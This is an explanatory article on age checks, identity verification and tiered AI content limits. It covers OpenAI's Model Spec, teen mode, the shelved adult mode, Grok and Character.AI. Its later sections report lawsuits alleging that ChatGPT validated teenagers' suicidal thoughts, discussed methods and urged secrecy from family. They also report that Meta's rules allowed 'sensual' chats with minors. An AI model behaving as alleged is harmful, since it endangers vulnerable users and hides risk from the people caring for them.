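# Age checks, identity verification and different AI content limits for different users

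## How a user's age or identity can change what an AI model will say

An AI chatbot asked for an explicit sex scene, a killing described in close-up or the steps of a cyberattack may refuse, give a milder version or suggest looking elsewhere. The point at which it does so, for a given kind of request, is a content limit. On many topics companies still set one limit for everybody, but increasingly they let it depend on who is asking. A verified adult, a likely teenager, a vetted virologist and a bank under contract can then type the same words and get different answers. OpenAI wrote in *Building towards age prediction* that ChatGPT should not give adults and 15-year-olds the same answers.

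Age limits on films, magazines and websites apply to finished material, which someone can classify and keep away from children. American state laws on pornography sites mostly work this way, and typically apply once a third or more of a site's content is pornographic. Tech Policy Press' *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (2025) explains why this approach fits chatbots badly. A chatbot has no stock of content to count. It generates each answer when the user asks, and the answer can differ the next time, so nobody can screen it in advance. A company can instead control how the model, and the software around it, treat a kind of request from a kind of account.

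### Where a company can set the limit

An AI model's responses can be adjusted for a user's age or identity in four places: the model's training, the developer's instructions to the model, separate screening software, and the user's account settings.

A company trains its model to decline certain requests, and these refusals stay in the model whatever software runs around it. OpenAI publishes the behaviour it trains towards in a document called the Model Spec. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) gives every instruction a level of authority, and the model should follow the higher level when two instructions conflict. Root rules are at the top, and no message in a conversation can override them, even one from OpenAI. System rules come next, and OpenAI can change them by adding a system message, which is text the user does not normally see. The developer's instructions rank third and the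 user's fourth, followed by guidelines that context alone can override. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing.

The system level matters most for treating users differently. OpenAI created it because some rules might need to vary with the product or with characteristics of the user, such as age. The Model Spec is partly a target, however. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the models in use do not yet fully match the spec, which covers only the model and leaves out much of the product around it.

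A developer here is a business that builds an application on another company's model. It might tell the model to avoid all gore in a homework helper, or to use a darker tone in a fiction app. The developer's instructions take priority over the user's but cannot override root or system rules. The user may never learn that these instructions exist.

The third layer is the safeguard classifier, a separate AI system that screens requests or answers and can block them or send them to another model. OpenAI offers one, gpt-oss-safeguard, which checks material against a written policy. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) supplied six ready-made policies for it, including one on graphic violence and one on romantic or violent role-play. Developers can apply these to live conversations or to stored material afterwards. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* explains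 that the classifier only classifies the material, and developers decide what, if anything, to do with the result. This layer is easier to adjust than training because developers can tighten a limit by rewriting the policy, without retraining the model.

Account settings are the part of the system that users can see. ChatGPT has a "Reduce sensitive content" switch that makes its answers more cautious on topics including gore, violent role-play and unhealthy dieting.

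### One violent scene, two accounts

Suppose a novelist asks ChatGPT for a knife fight that ends in a death, told wound by wound. The October 2025 Model Spec has a rule against extreme gore, with exceptions for artistic and some other contexts. A novel is an artistic context, so an adult has a fair chance of getting the scene. But OpenAI placed this rule at the system level, so the company can apply it differently to different groups of accounts.

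In December 2025 OpenAI added Under-18 Principles, which cover users aged 13 to 17, to its Model Spec. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) describes the result as "extra care" in higher-risk areas, including graphic content, self-harm, sexualised role-play, disordered eating and dangerous substances. The model can take that care with the novelist's request only if something marks the account as a teenager's, because a 15-year-old and a 50-year-old can write the same sentence.

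As of late 2026, OpenAI has three sources of information about a ChatGPT user's age, according to its *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. The user states a date of birth. Software then estimates whether the user is under 18 from how the account is used, such as general topics and times of day, and this estimate can override the stated date. A user who disputes the estimate can in many cases prove their age to Persona, an outside company, with a live selfie or a government identity document. The result is a category, under 18 or 18 and over, which the user can see in the settings but cannot edit.

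When the category is set to under 18, the account moves to ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced in August. The "Reduce sensitive content" setting is on, and the teenager cannot turn it off. The young novelist will probably get the fight scene without the anatomical detail. In a similar example in the Model Spec, a user asks for a steamy story about sex on a train, and the recommended answer keeps the tension but leaves out the explicit parts. It is harder to predict how much blood will remain in a given scene, because OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT* says only that the setting makes certain responses less likely. A parent with a linked account may be able to turn the setting off, but the other teen protections stay in force.

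For users whose category is 18 or over, the setting is off unless they turn it on. But a school or other organisation that runs a ChatGPT workspace can impose it on its members, including adults, so a novelist might get the full scene on a personal account and a tamer one on a workspace account.

The same request can produce a different scene if the system puts the user in the wrong age category. A 30-year-old whose pattern of use looks like a teenager's (a misflagged adult) gets the teenager's scene until Persona confirms that they are an adult. A 15-year-old who gave a false birth date and whose account raises no suspicion (a missed minor) gets the adult's scene. OpenAI said in December 2025 that it would treat uncertain cases as under 18. That choice should reduce the number of missed minors but increase the number of misflagged adults, and no threshold eliminates both errors.

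All this concerns ChatGPT accounts. When another business builds an application on the same model, the model cannot detect from the conversation whether there is a separate end user, as OpenAI acknowledges, let alone how old that person is. The business has to find out its users' ages and apply the limits itself, and the ready-made classifier policies are meant to help.

### Two kinds of limit

People debating "adult" AI and "verified" AI often treat two kinds of limit as one, though they have little in common. The novelist's book can illustrate the difference.

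The artistic exception does not apply if the novelist's murderer is a chemist and the novelist wants a correct synthesis of the poison. In the October 2025 Model Spec, the rule against detailed, actionable instructions for serious harm is a root rule. OpenAI illustrates it with methamphetamine. The model may describe the drug and its dangers in general terms but must not give quantities, temperatures or durations, whatever the context. An adult who has shown a passport can therefore get the stabbing scene but not instructions for making the poison.

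Treating the two requests differently makes sense because the limits protect different people. The limits on gore, sexual content and romantic role-play exist mainly to protect the reader, as does much of the added caution with teenagers about self-harm. A society that lets adults read what they like has a reason to lift these limits at 18. The limit on the recipe exists to protect whoever might drink the poison, and that person is no safer if the user is over 18.

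Much of the difficulty lies with dual-use requests, which serve both legitimate work and serious harm. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* gave a simple example in 2024. A security company may want a batch of phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords, to train software to detect such emails. A scammer wants the same emails to send to victims. Both are very likely adults, so both would pass an age check. They differ in their employer, their authority to do the work and their purpose, which can't be learned from a date of birth. The same is true of a virologist and a would-be poisoner who ask how a pathogen spreads.

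The model can't settle the matter by asking, either. OpenAI notes that a model rarely has full information about a user's situation or intent, or about what the user will do with an answer. Users can describe themselves in the request, but they can easily make the description up. The Model Spec gives the example of a user who states his age and family circumstances and asks the model to change his vote. The recommended answer offers general arguments rather than ones tailored to him, because otherwise anyone could get tailored arguments by posing as the person they wanted to manipulate.

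Companies that want to help the security tester but not the scammer therefore need evidence from outside the conversation. Some have set up trusted access programmes, which give vetted people or organisations fewer refusals or a more permissive model. These programmes check who applicants are, where they work and what the work is for. Confirming someone's identity may deter misuse, because the company knows whom to hold responsible, but the company still has to infer that person's intentions.

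The two kinds do not cover everything. Sexual content about minors is off limits to every user, regardless of proof of age or employment. Self-harm belongs partly to both kinds. Teenagers get added caution on the subject, while OpenAI counts instructions for self-harm among the harmful requests whoever makes them. The distinction still helps show which arguments apply to which limits. "Treat adults like adults" is an argument about erotica and gore, and it doesn't support releasing a virology protocol. Similarly, the risk of a spy slipping through vetting is a problem for trusted access but is irrelevant to whether a 40-year-old may read a bloody thriller.

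### Ways of establishing age and identity

Age assurance means any method of finding out whether a user is above or below a given age. The weakest form is self-declaration, where the user states an age or birth date and nobody checks it. Age verification establishes age from a record, such as an identity document, a bank record or an official credential. Age estimation is a guess based on a physical trait, usually the face in a photograph. Age prediction, sometimes called age inference, is a guess based on how someone uses an account.

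Identity verification establishes which person or organisation holds an account. This is more than an age check establishes, though both can start from the same document. When a ChatGPT user uploads a driving licence, Persona checks the date of birth and compares the photograph with a selfie. OpenAI says Persona then passes on the age information but not the document. If Persona also passed on the name, the same upload would serve as identity verification.

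Companies use the terms "age verification" and "age estimation" loosely. OpenAI calls the whole Persona step "age verification", but for a user who supplies only a selfie, it is age estimation. The difference matters when a company says it has "verified" its adult users, because an age estimated from a face has a margin of error that a genuine passport does not.

### Models that need no account

Limits added outside a model's training work only if whoever runs the model wants them. A company that runs a model on its own computers can check the user's account, add a system message and use a classifier to filter content. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its answers, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run these models without the company's controls. OpenAI's classifier is itself an open-weight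 model, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* directs users to the download on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models.

A person who runs an open-weight model at home has no account with its developer, so no age category or teen setting applies. There is also no classifier unless they install one. The model's trained refusals come with the weights, but a user with some skill can weaken them by training the model further.

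People may get around both kinds of limit by using a different service or an open model. Tech Policy Press warned in September 2025 that strict age checks could push minors towards foreign services or towards open models on their own machines, where they would have the least protection. Its evidence was an analogy with pornography, where some users moved to sites that ignored the law after American states and Britain brought in age checks. Similarly, an applicant who fails the vetting for dual-use help could turn to an open model. This matters less if the open model is much worse than the restricted one at the skill the applicant wants.

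### What people disagree about

Some people want companies to lift the limits on sex and violence for adults who prove their age. Others want the law to require age checks, since few teenagers will volunteer for the stricter version. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) defends giving teenagers access with added protections, and compares keeping them off AI until adulthood to telling an earlier generation to stay off the internet until 18. Supporters of trusted access think that blanket refusals hold back the scientists and security staff who protect everyone else. Businesses that buy access to models tend to prefer setting the limits by contract. Critics of most of these positions object to sorting users at all, or doubt that it can work. The doubts raised in Tech Policy Press include threats to privacy, the chilling of lawful speech and the ways users adapt to get around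 the rules.

Part of the disagreement is about values, such as how many adults it is fair to inconvenience to catch one more 15-year-old. A larger part is about questions that evidence can help answer. How often does an age check get the age wrong, and for whom? What must users hand over to pass one, and who ends up holding it? Does a teen version protect the teenagers who use it, and do they stay on it? Does vetting people by name and employer identify those who can safely be trusted with dangerous help? The law matters too, since some places already require age checks and any US law must respect the constitutional protection of free speech.

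## The case for giving verified adults fewer limits

Adults in the United States, Britain and most of Europe may lawfully read and write erotic novels. A company cannot fully respect that freedom if children also use its chatbot and everybody has the same limit, because the company has to choose that limit with its youngest users in mind. OpenAI intends ChatGPT for people aged 13 and over, so a limit that suited a 13-year-old would also restrict a 50-year-old novelist. People who want fewer limits for adults say that companies should distinguish adults from children. A company that does this can loosen the limit for adults and tighten it for teenagers at the same time.

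Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made this argument in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025), published in September 2025 on the day OpenAI announced its work on age prediction. He described privacy, freedom and the protection of teenagers as conflicting principles. He argued that adults should be able to use ChatGPT as they like within "very broad bounds of safety", but that for teenagers, safety comes before privacy and freedom.

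Altman gave two examples. He said ChatGPT should not flirt much by default. It should flirt with an adult who asks for it, but not with a teenager. In the second example, which he called much more difficult, ChatGPT should not explain how to commit suicide by default, but should help an adult write a story in which a character commits suicide. It should not discuss suicide with a teenager, even for creative writing. A 17-year-old who wants to write about a friend's suicide would therefore not get the help that an 18-year-old would.

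Altman wrote that OpenAI might ask for identity documents in some cases or countries, which he called a privacy compromise for adults but a worthwhile one. Under his proposal, adults would give up some privacy in return for fewer limits, which is fair to them only if OpenAI does loosen the limits.

### What OpenAI's Model Spec says about mature content

OpenAI's written policy had been moving in this direction for some time. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), published that February, promised freedom to create with AI "without arbitrary restrictions". Some users thought ChatGPT was more restrictive than the policy. *Enable Age-Appropriate Erotic Content*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, complained that ChatGPT still refused immersive erotic role-play between fictional, consenting adults when the user was an adult. The post pointed out that the April 2025 Model Spec classed erotica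 as sensitive content, which the model may produce in appropriate contexts, and prohibited only sexual content involving minors.

The October 2025 version gives the complaint some support. Its rule on extreme gore also covers erotica and depictions of illegal or non-consensual sex, with the same exception for artistic contexts. A short story is surely an artistic context, yet the recommended answer to the request for a steamy train story is not sexually explicit.

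In a note under the rule, OpenAI wrote that many users and developers had supported a "grown-up mode" since the first Model Spec in May 2024. The company said it was exploring ways to allow erotica and gore in age-appropriate settings, both in ChatGPT and in applications that other businesses build on its models. It ruled out revenge porn and sexual deepfakes, which are fabricated sexual images of real people. OpenAI did not commit to allowing either erotica or gore, and the rule against erotica stayed in force.

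OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganised the document around five values, including human agency. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows AI closely, reviewed the changes and judged the new version "philosophically and practically similar" to the old one. Mowshowitz quotes a passage, close in spirit to Altman's argument, in which OpenAI warns that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants risks "paternalism or worse". But the passage is about following instructions in general, and its example is a user who might regret sending an angry email.

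### Adult mode, from announcement to shelving

Altman announced what became known as adult mode on X on 14 October 2025. *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025), a press release issued the next day by the office of California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, quotes the main passages. Altman wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health. From December, as OpenAI extended its age checks, it would allow more, "like erotica for verified adults". He also promised chatbot personalities that could "act like a friend". Bauer-Kahan objected that the announcement came less than 24 hours after California's governor vetoed a bill to require safeguards for minors who use companion chatbots. OpenAI had lobbied against such legislation.

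Other people criticised the plan too, and Altman defended it the day after announcing it. He wrote in a post that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). *OpenAI's Sam Altman clarifies "adult model" plans amid erotica backlash* (Storyboard18, 2025) reports that he also added a condition, that OpenAI would treat users in a mental health crisis "very differently" from other users. An age check can't identify those users because a birth date doesn't show whether an adult is in crisis, so the plan needed a second way of sorting users.

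OpenAI did not launch adult mode in December. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, gave early 2026 as the new date, according to Built In's *ChatGPT Is Relaxing Its Rules Around Sexual Content*. OpenAI then postponed the feature again, saying it had higher priorities, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again*. It had also narrowed the plan to text only, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. On 25 March 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the project indefinitely.

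Nothing suggests that OpenAI has revived the project. In September 2026 it still had no launch date, and ChatGPT still restricted requests for erotica, according to *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica. By then OpenAI had launched ChatGPT for Teens and was using age prediction on adults, which delivered the stricter half of Altman's exchange, but it had not released the erotica he had promised adults.

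### Why OpenAI shelved it

The one reason OpenAI gave the Financial Times on the record was that it wanted long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before it decided anything. Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026), which summarises the report, notes that hard data on those effects is lacking. The Financial Times and the Wall Street Journal reported the other reasons, partly from unnamed people.

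OpenAI's own advisers had objected first. *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), published on the day of Altman's October post, introduced a panel of outside specialists whom OpenAI had asked to help define healthy interactions with AI for all ages. When OpenAI briefed them on adult mode in January 2026, all eight opposed it. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* reports their two main arguments, that erotica could make users emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would inevitably get around the protections. One adviser mentioned users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, and said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI continued the project for about two more months.

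OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, alleges that the chatbot discussed methods of suicide with him more than 200 times. In the week it shelved adult mode, OpenAI listed these lawsuits among the main risks to its business in a document for investors.

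The age check was not ready either. Altman had promised erotica for "verified" adults, but The Next Web describes a system that relied on age prediction rather than identity checks, and at one point it reportedly misclassified about 12 per cent of minors as adults. But The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* notes that the app's code referred to planned age verification for the feature, so OpenAI may have intended a stricter check for adult mode than for ChatGPT as a whole.

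OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and engineers also found this training harder to reverse reliably than expected. When they used training data that included sexual material, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality, which were difficult to filter out.

Some employees doubted that an erotic chatbot fitted OpenAI's mission of building AI that benefits humanity, and some investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside". OpenAI closed its video app Sora in the same week that it shelved the chatbot, and AFP's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) describes both decisions as part of an effort to drop what executives called peripheral projects. OpenAI might have shelved the chatbot even with a perfect age check, so the decision is weak evidence of how much any single objection mattered.

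### What happened when xAI allowed sexual content

Elon Musk's company xAI gave its chatbot, Grok, flirtatious companion characters, including an anime avatar, and an image generator, Grok Imagine, with a "Spicy" mode. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Eases Rules*, the Spicy mode produced sexualised deepfakes of celebrities with limited moderation. eWeek cited Grok to show how quickly such material spreads "without strict checks".

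People used Grok to "nudify" photographs of real people, including children, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*, and AFP reports that this drew condemnation around the world. It also alarmed OpenAI's investors and damaged the case for adult mode there, according to Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026). Axios found that large technology companies were retreating from AI pornography even as demand for it boomed. The Next Web adds that smaller companies, which attract less scrutiny, serve that market.

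The argument for adult autonomy is about limits that protect the user, but the nudified photographs made with Grok harmed the people in them. Even a flawless age check would not have prevented that harm. Preventing it requires a limit that applies to every user, such as the one OpenAI set on sexual deepfakes. Grok therefore does not show what would have happened if OpenAI had gone ahead with its adult mode, and a text-only version would not have produced images.

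A stricter age check would have mattered more for the companion characters, since it could keep a 15-year-old away from a flirtatious avatar. Grok's developer and OpenAI both set out to allow some sexual content and also got kinds that hardly anyone defends, though the problem took a different form at each company. A company that loosens one limit has to keep enforcing related limits, and that takes work even if every user is an adult.

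### Does the shelving count against the principle?

Most of the reported reasons do not count against giving verified adults fewer limits. The errors in age prediction are a reason not to use prediction for this purpose. OpenAI could instead have asked for an identity document from anyone who wanted erotica, as the word "verified" implied. Adults who objected could have gone without the feature, so only those who wanted it would have given up privacy. Some teenagers would still have borrowed a parent's account, and it is fair to ask how many is too many, but that question is about the check. The training problem was a fault in the product, and the investors were weighing OpenAI's reputation and revenue, which have no bearing on what an adult should be free to read.

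Even a perfect age check would not resolve the advisers' worry about emotional dependence. The case for adult freedom draws much of its appeal from a comparison with books and films, but a chatbot differs from them because it replies, adapts to one person and can play that person's lover every night. 404 Media quotes a worry that romantic relationships with chatbots would leave users "pretty vulnerable to the AI company". The company may also profit if users keep coming back, which makes it a poor judge of whether their attachment is healthy.

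It is hard to say how much weight this deserves. The deaths the adviser mentioned followed intense bonds that people had formed with ChatGPT without an adult mode. They are evidence that attachment to a chatbot can be dangerous, but they provide little evidence about whether explicit text makes it more dangerous. It was reasonable for OpenAI to want research on that question, though the company has set no date by which the research should settle it.

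The case for adult freedom is strong for explicit writing but unproven for romantic companionship, where the advisers' objection applies much more. A novelist who wants an explicit scene is using ChatGPT as a writing tool, and the objection barely applies to that request. It applies fully to a user who wants a chatbot to be a devoted partner, even if the conversation never becomes explicit. Altman's October post announced both erotica and friend-like personalities, and the debate has tended to treat them as a single proposal. A company could allow erotica and stay cautious about friend-like personalities.

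Some opponents object to adults using these products at all. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group against pornography, responded to Altman that nobody, including adults, should have erotic role-play with a chatbot, 404 Media reports. A better age check or a safer product would therefore not persuade the group.

In *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, the technology writer Mike Elgan (2026) argues that the teen version shows OpenAI knows how to make its chatbot less harmful but withholds the improvements from adults because the harms are profitable. This is unconvincing for sex and gore, since adults who want tamer answers can turn on the "Reduce sensitive content" setting. The argument is stronger for another teen protection, which bars the chatbot from suggesting that it has personal feelings for the user. Adults have a clear interest in choosing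 what they read, but it is less obvious that they gain any freedom when a chatbot suggests, unasked, that it has feelings for them.

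## The case for age checks required by law

OpenAI chose to check its users' ages and decides how strict the check is, so it could also relax or drop the check. Child-safety groups, bereaved parents and the legislators who side with them want the law to require age checks. They do not want the protection of minors to depend on a company's choice, and they expect companies left to themselves to check weakly or not at all.

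Most minors in Britain and the United States now use chatbots, according to two surveys cited by Olunrewaju in *How countries are regulating AI companion chatbots to protect children*. Internet Matters, a British online-safety organisation, reported in 2025 that 64 per cent of the UK children it surveyed, aged 9 to 17, had used one. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, found the same percentage among US teenagers, and about three in ten said they used chatbots every day. Character.AI, a companion chatbot service whose users talk to fictional characters, had about 20 million users in October 2025. SiliconANGLE (2025) put the share under 18 at about 10 per cent, or 2 million people. The real number was probably higher, since minors who had given a false birth date would not be counted.

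### Why advocates do not trust companies to check

Olunrewaju notes that many services rely mainly on self-declaration. A child can get past this by typing a different birth year. A guide to Character.AI on Hwb, the Welsh government's education website, says that users can easily enter a fake age. Self-declaration identifies only the minors who answer honestly, and they are presumably the least determined to get in. Some services do not ask for an age at all. Koh (2026), in *Mandate age checks on AI chatbots to protect minors*, points out that anyone can use Google's Gemini without an account, so Google's protections for registered teenagers do not cover teenagers who use it that way.

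Advocates also argue that companies benefit from not knowing users' ages. A company that knows a user is 14 has to act, and will probably lose some of that user's time or money by doing so, whereas a company that doesn't know can say the child broke the rules. OpenAI's defence against the family of Adam Raine, the 16-year-old who died in April 2025, is an example. According to EMARKETER's *OpenAI defends ChatGPT amid lawsuits over mental health harms*, OpenAI noted that users under 18 need a parent's consent, and alleged that Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT had contributed to the harm. The family alleges that ChatGPT had no age verification or parental controls, which would mean OpenAI couldn't tell when a user broke its consent rule.

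Several American states now make a similar complaint in court. In October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly for allegedly making unfounded claims that its products were safe. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes a secondary claim, that the company collected children's data without proper consent and without taking appropriate steps to identify which users were children. Many of the allegations repeat ones that states had made against Meta, which agreed in August to pay $17 billion, according to Michigan Public's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). Sums that large give companies a financial reason to find out which users are children, even without a new law. But lawsuits come after the harm and take years, while a legal duty to check ages would apply before a child's first conversation.

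Competition also discourages companies from checking ages. Koh argues that unless all companies check ages in a consistent way, users will move to the chatbots with the fewest restrictions. A company that checked alone would lose teenagers and some adults who dislike being checked, and the teenagers might be no safer on the services they moved to. A law that binds every company would remove most of that disadvantage. It still wouldn't reach foreign services and open-weight models, so it would help most if most minors would otherwise use the large, well-known services, which seems likely but is hard to prove.

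Advocates can point to Meta as an example of what a company may allow when its own policy is the only limit. Tech Policy Press recounts a Reuters investigation which found that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with minors.

### Why an age rating may not be enough

Advocates worry most about a danger that builds up over weeks of conversation with a chatbot and may involve nothing that a film rating board would object to. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) blamed the basic design of chatbots, which encourages users to form emotional bonds because chatbots seem human, can talk at length and remember personal details. Teenagers may be more at risk because they may not understand a chatbot's limitations, and because isolation and mental health problems have become much more common among them.

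A lawsuit over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, illustrates the concern. His family alleges that after he mentioned a book about the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor and drew him into increasingly dark discussions. A filter for sex or gore would not have blocked a conversation about Stoicism. According to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), the suit says that Habib later asked whether he should kill himself, and that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone.

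A stricter age check might have given him more protection if ChatGPT was treating him as an adult. If it was already treating him as a teenager, the protections failed, and a better check would not have helped.

### The lawsuits over teenagers' deaths

The first of these cases to attract wide attention was *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI in a Florida federal court in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She alleged that the company had targeted him with "hypersexualised and frighteningly realistic experiences" and that he no longer wanted to live outside the chatbot's fictional world. The judge let most of her claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covered the chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of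 Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

In January 2026 Character.AI, its two founders and Google agreed to settle Garcia's suit and four others, as Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The terms are confidential. No jury heard the case and a settlement is not an admission of wrongdoing, so it remains unresolved whether the chatbot caused Sewell's death.

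*Raine v. OpenAI* is still being litigated. In their *First Amended Complaint* (2025), Matthew and Maria Raine allege that their son Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and that within months it had become his closest confidant. They say it validated his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and urged him to hide his feelings from his family. They blame deliberate design choices that OpenAI made under pressure from competitors, including persistent memory, human-like displays of empathy and a tendency to agree with the user. They also allege that in May 2024 OpenAI stopped instructing ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm and instead instructed it to stay in the conversation.

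OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he told it he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. OpenAI adds in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint quoted selected parts of his chats that need more context.

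Judge Ethan Schulman of a California court in San Francisco is handling the Raine case together with similar ones. There were 12 cases at first and 33 by December 2026. A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says it is a service, which would exempt the company from the stricter standards of product liability law. In July the plaintiffs' lawyers told the court that the number of suits could reach 50 or more, and the litigation could last for years, according to Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*.

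These cases support age checks less directly than advocates tend to suggest. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) gives the ages of the people who died in five of the early cases as 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Even a perfect age check would have classed three of the five as adults. The Raines ask the court to order mandatory age verification, but they also ask that ChatGPT refuse to discuss suicide methods, with no way around the refusals, and automatically end conversations on the subject. Those changes would protect users of any age. Zhang Renwen, a communication researcher in Singapore whom Koh interviewed, would go further and make the youth safety filters the default for everyone.

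Advocates can accept all that and still want age checks, because some protections make sense only for minors. The Raines, for example, want OpenAI to tell parents when a child expresses suicidal thoughts, and the company can't do that unless it knows which users are children.

### Character.AI closes open-ended chat to minors

On 29 October 2025, while Garcia's case and others were pending, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat with its characters for users under 18 by 25 November. According to Fortune (2025), it limited them to two hours a day until then and planned to lower that cap in stages. Teenagers could still use the characters to make things such as videos and stories. Koh reports that the ban was still in place in August 2026.

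Character.AI's explanation helps the advocates because a company built on open-ended chat was conceding that filtering it might not be enough. The company said regulators had asked how such chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". But it had other reasons to act, and its announcement cited no internal safety research and did not mention the lawsuits, as Futurism points out. The announcement is therefore better evidence of the pressure on the company than of how its chatbots affect teenagers.

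To enforce the ban, Character.AI first predicts users' ages from login information, activity on the platform and third-party data. PiunikaWeb (2025) reports that the company expected this step to settle most cases without asking for more personal data. Users flagged as minors can send a selfie to Persona, which also checks ages for ChatGPT. Persona asks for an identity document only if the selfie check fails. Character.AI says it never sees the documents and that Persona deletes them after a week.

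In November 2025 Character.AI's age checks covered only the United States and did not work smoothly. The system never asked some adults to verify their age, probably because it already considered them adults. It classed others as minors and gave them no option to upload a document, and they had to contact customer support. Child-safety advocates praised the company's ban, but it also raised questions about the age checks, according to Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025).

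Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, told CNBC he hoped the company's decision "raises the bar for everybody else" (quoted in eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*). Ten months later, Koh found that AI companies still had no consistent approach. Anthropic disables accounts that appear to belong to minors, while OpenAI and Google give teenagers a restricted version. Advocates would say this inconsistency is why they want a law requiring age checks.

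### Three demands that need different checks

People who call for mandatory age checks disagree about what companies should do with the result. Some want to bar minors from companion chatbots, some want minors to have a restricted version, and others want companies to get a parent's consent.

The GUARD Act, a US Senate bill announced the day before Character.AI's decision, proposed banning AI companions for minors. A ban needs a strong check because teenagers who give their real age lose access, which gives them a reason to lie. A typed birth date is therefore useless, and age prediction is doubtful because a new account has little history to judge. A strict ban would require a document or a face scan from every user, including adults. Character.AI avoids checking most adults this way by predicting ages first, but that lets in any minor whose account looks like an adult's.

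A ban must also define "companion chatbot." Adam Raine and Mathias Habib both used ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot, at first for schoolwork. A law limited to products sold as companions would not have covered either of them.

A restricted version for minors can work with a weaker check. A teenager who can still get help with essays and stories has less to gain by lying, and an adult mistaken for a minor loses some content but keeps the service. Age prediction may be good enough if adults can appeal. The more the two versions differ, the stronger the check has to be. If OpenAI had released erotica for adults, more teenagers would have wanted the adult version, and each minor who got past the check would have mattered more.

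Parental consent is the hardest requirement to check properly. The company has to establish that the user is a minor, that the person giving consent is an adult, and that this adult is the minor's parent or guardian. Passports can prove both ages but usually not the relationship. Without proof of the relationship, an older friend could consent, or the teenager could open a second account and pose as a parent.

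Parental consent also protects a child only if the parent knows about the danger. Charbel Habib, Mathias's father, said the family had felt their son was "totally safe" with ChatGPT. A parent who believes that would very likely give consent. Telling parents when a conversation turns dangerous, as the Raines propose, might have helped a family like his more.

### What minors would lose

The main objection is that minors benefit from chatbots, which they use to study and explore their interests. Some find it easier to raise an embarrassing question with a chatbot than with a person. Common Sense Media, an American group that rates media for families, acknowledges that at least two studies suggest companion chatbots may ease loneliness. But it considers that evidence shaky and warns of unhealthy attachments that could interfere with human relationships.

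Charbel Habib answers the objection in a press release from Tech Justice Law (2026), the advocacy group that represents the family. He accepts that AI will help to cure cancer and make people more productive, but says, "None of that happens in a chat with a fifteen-year-old." This is too broad, since a 15-year-old also benefits when a chatbot helps them understand geometry. A better reply for advocates is that minors can get help with geometry without a chatbot that acts as a close friend. That reply supports a restricted version for minors, or a narrow ban on companion chatbots, rather than keeping minors away from chatbots altogether.

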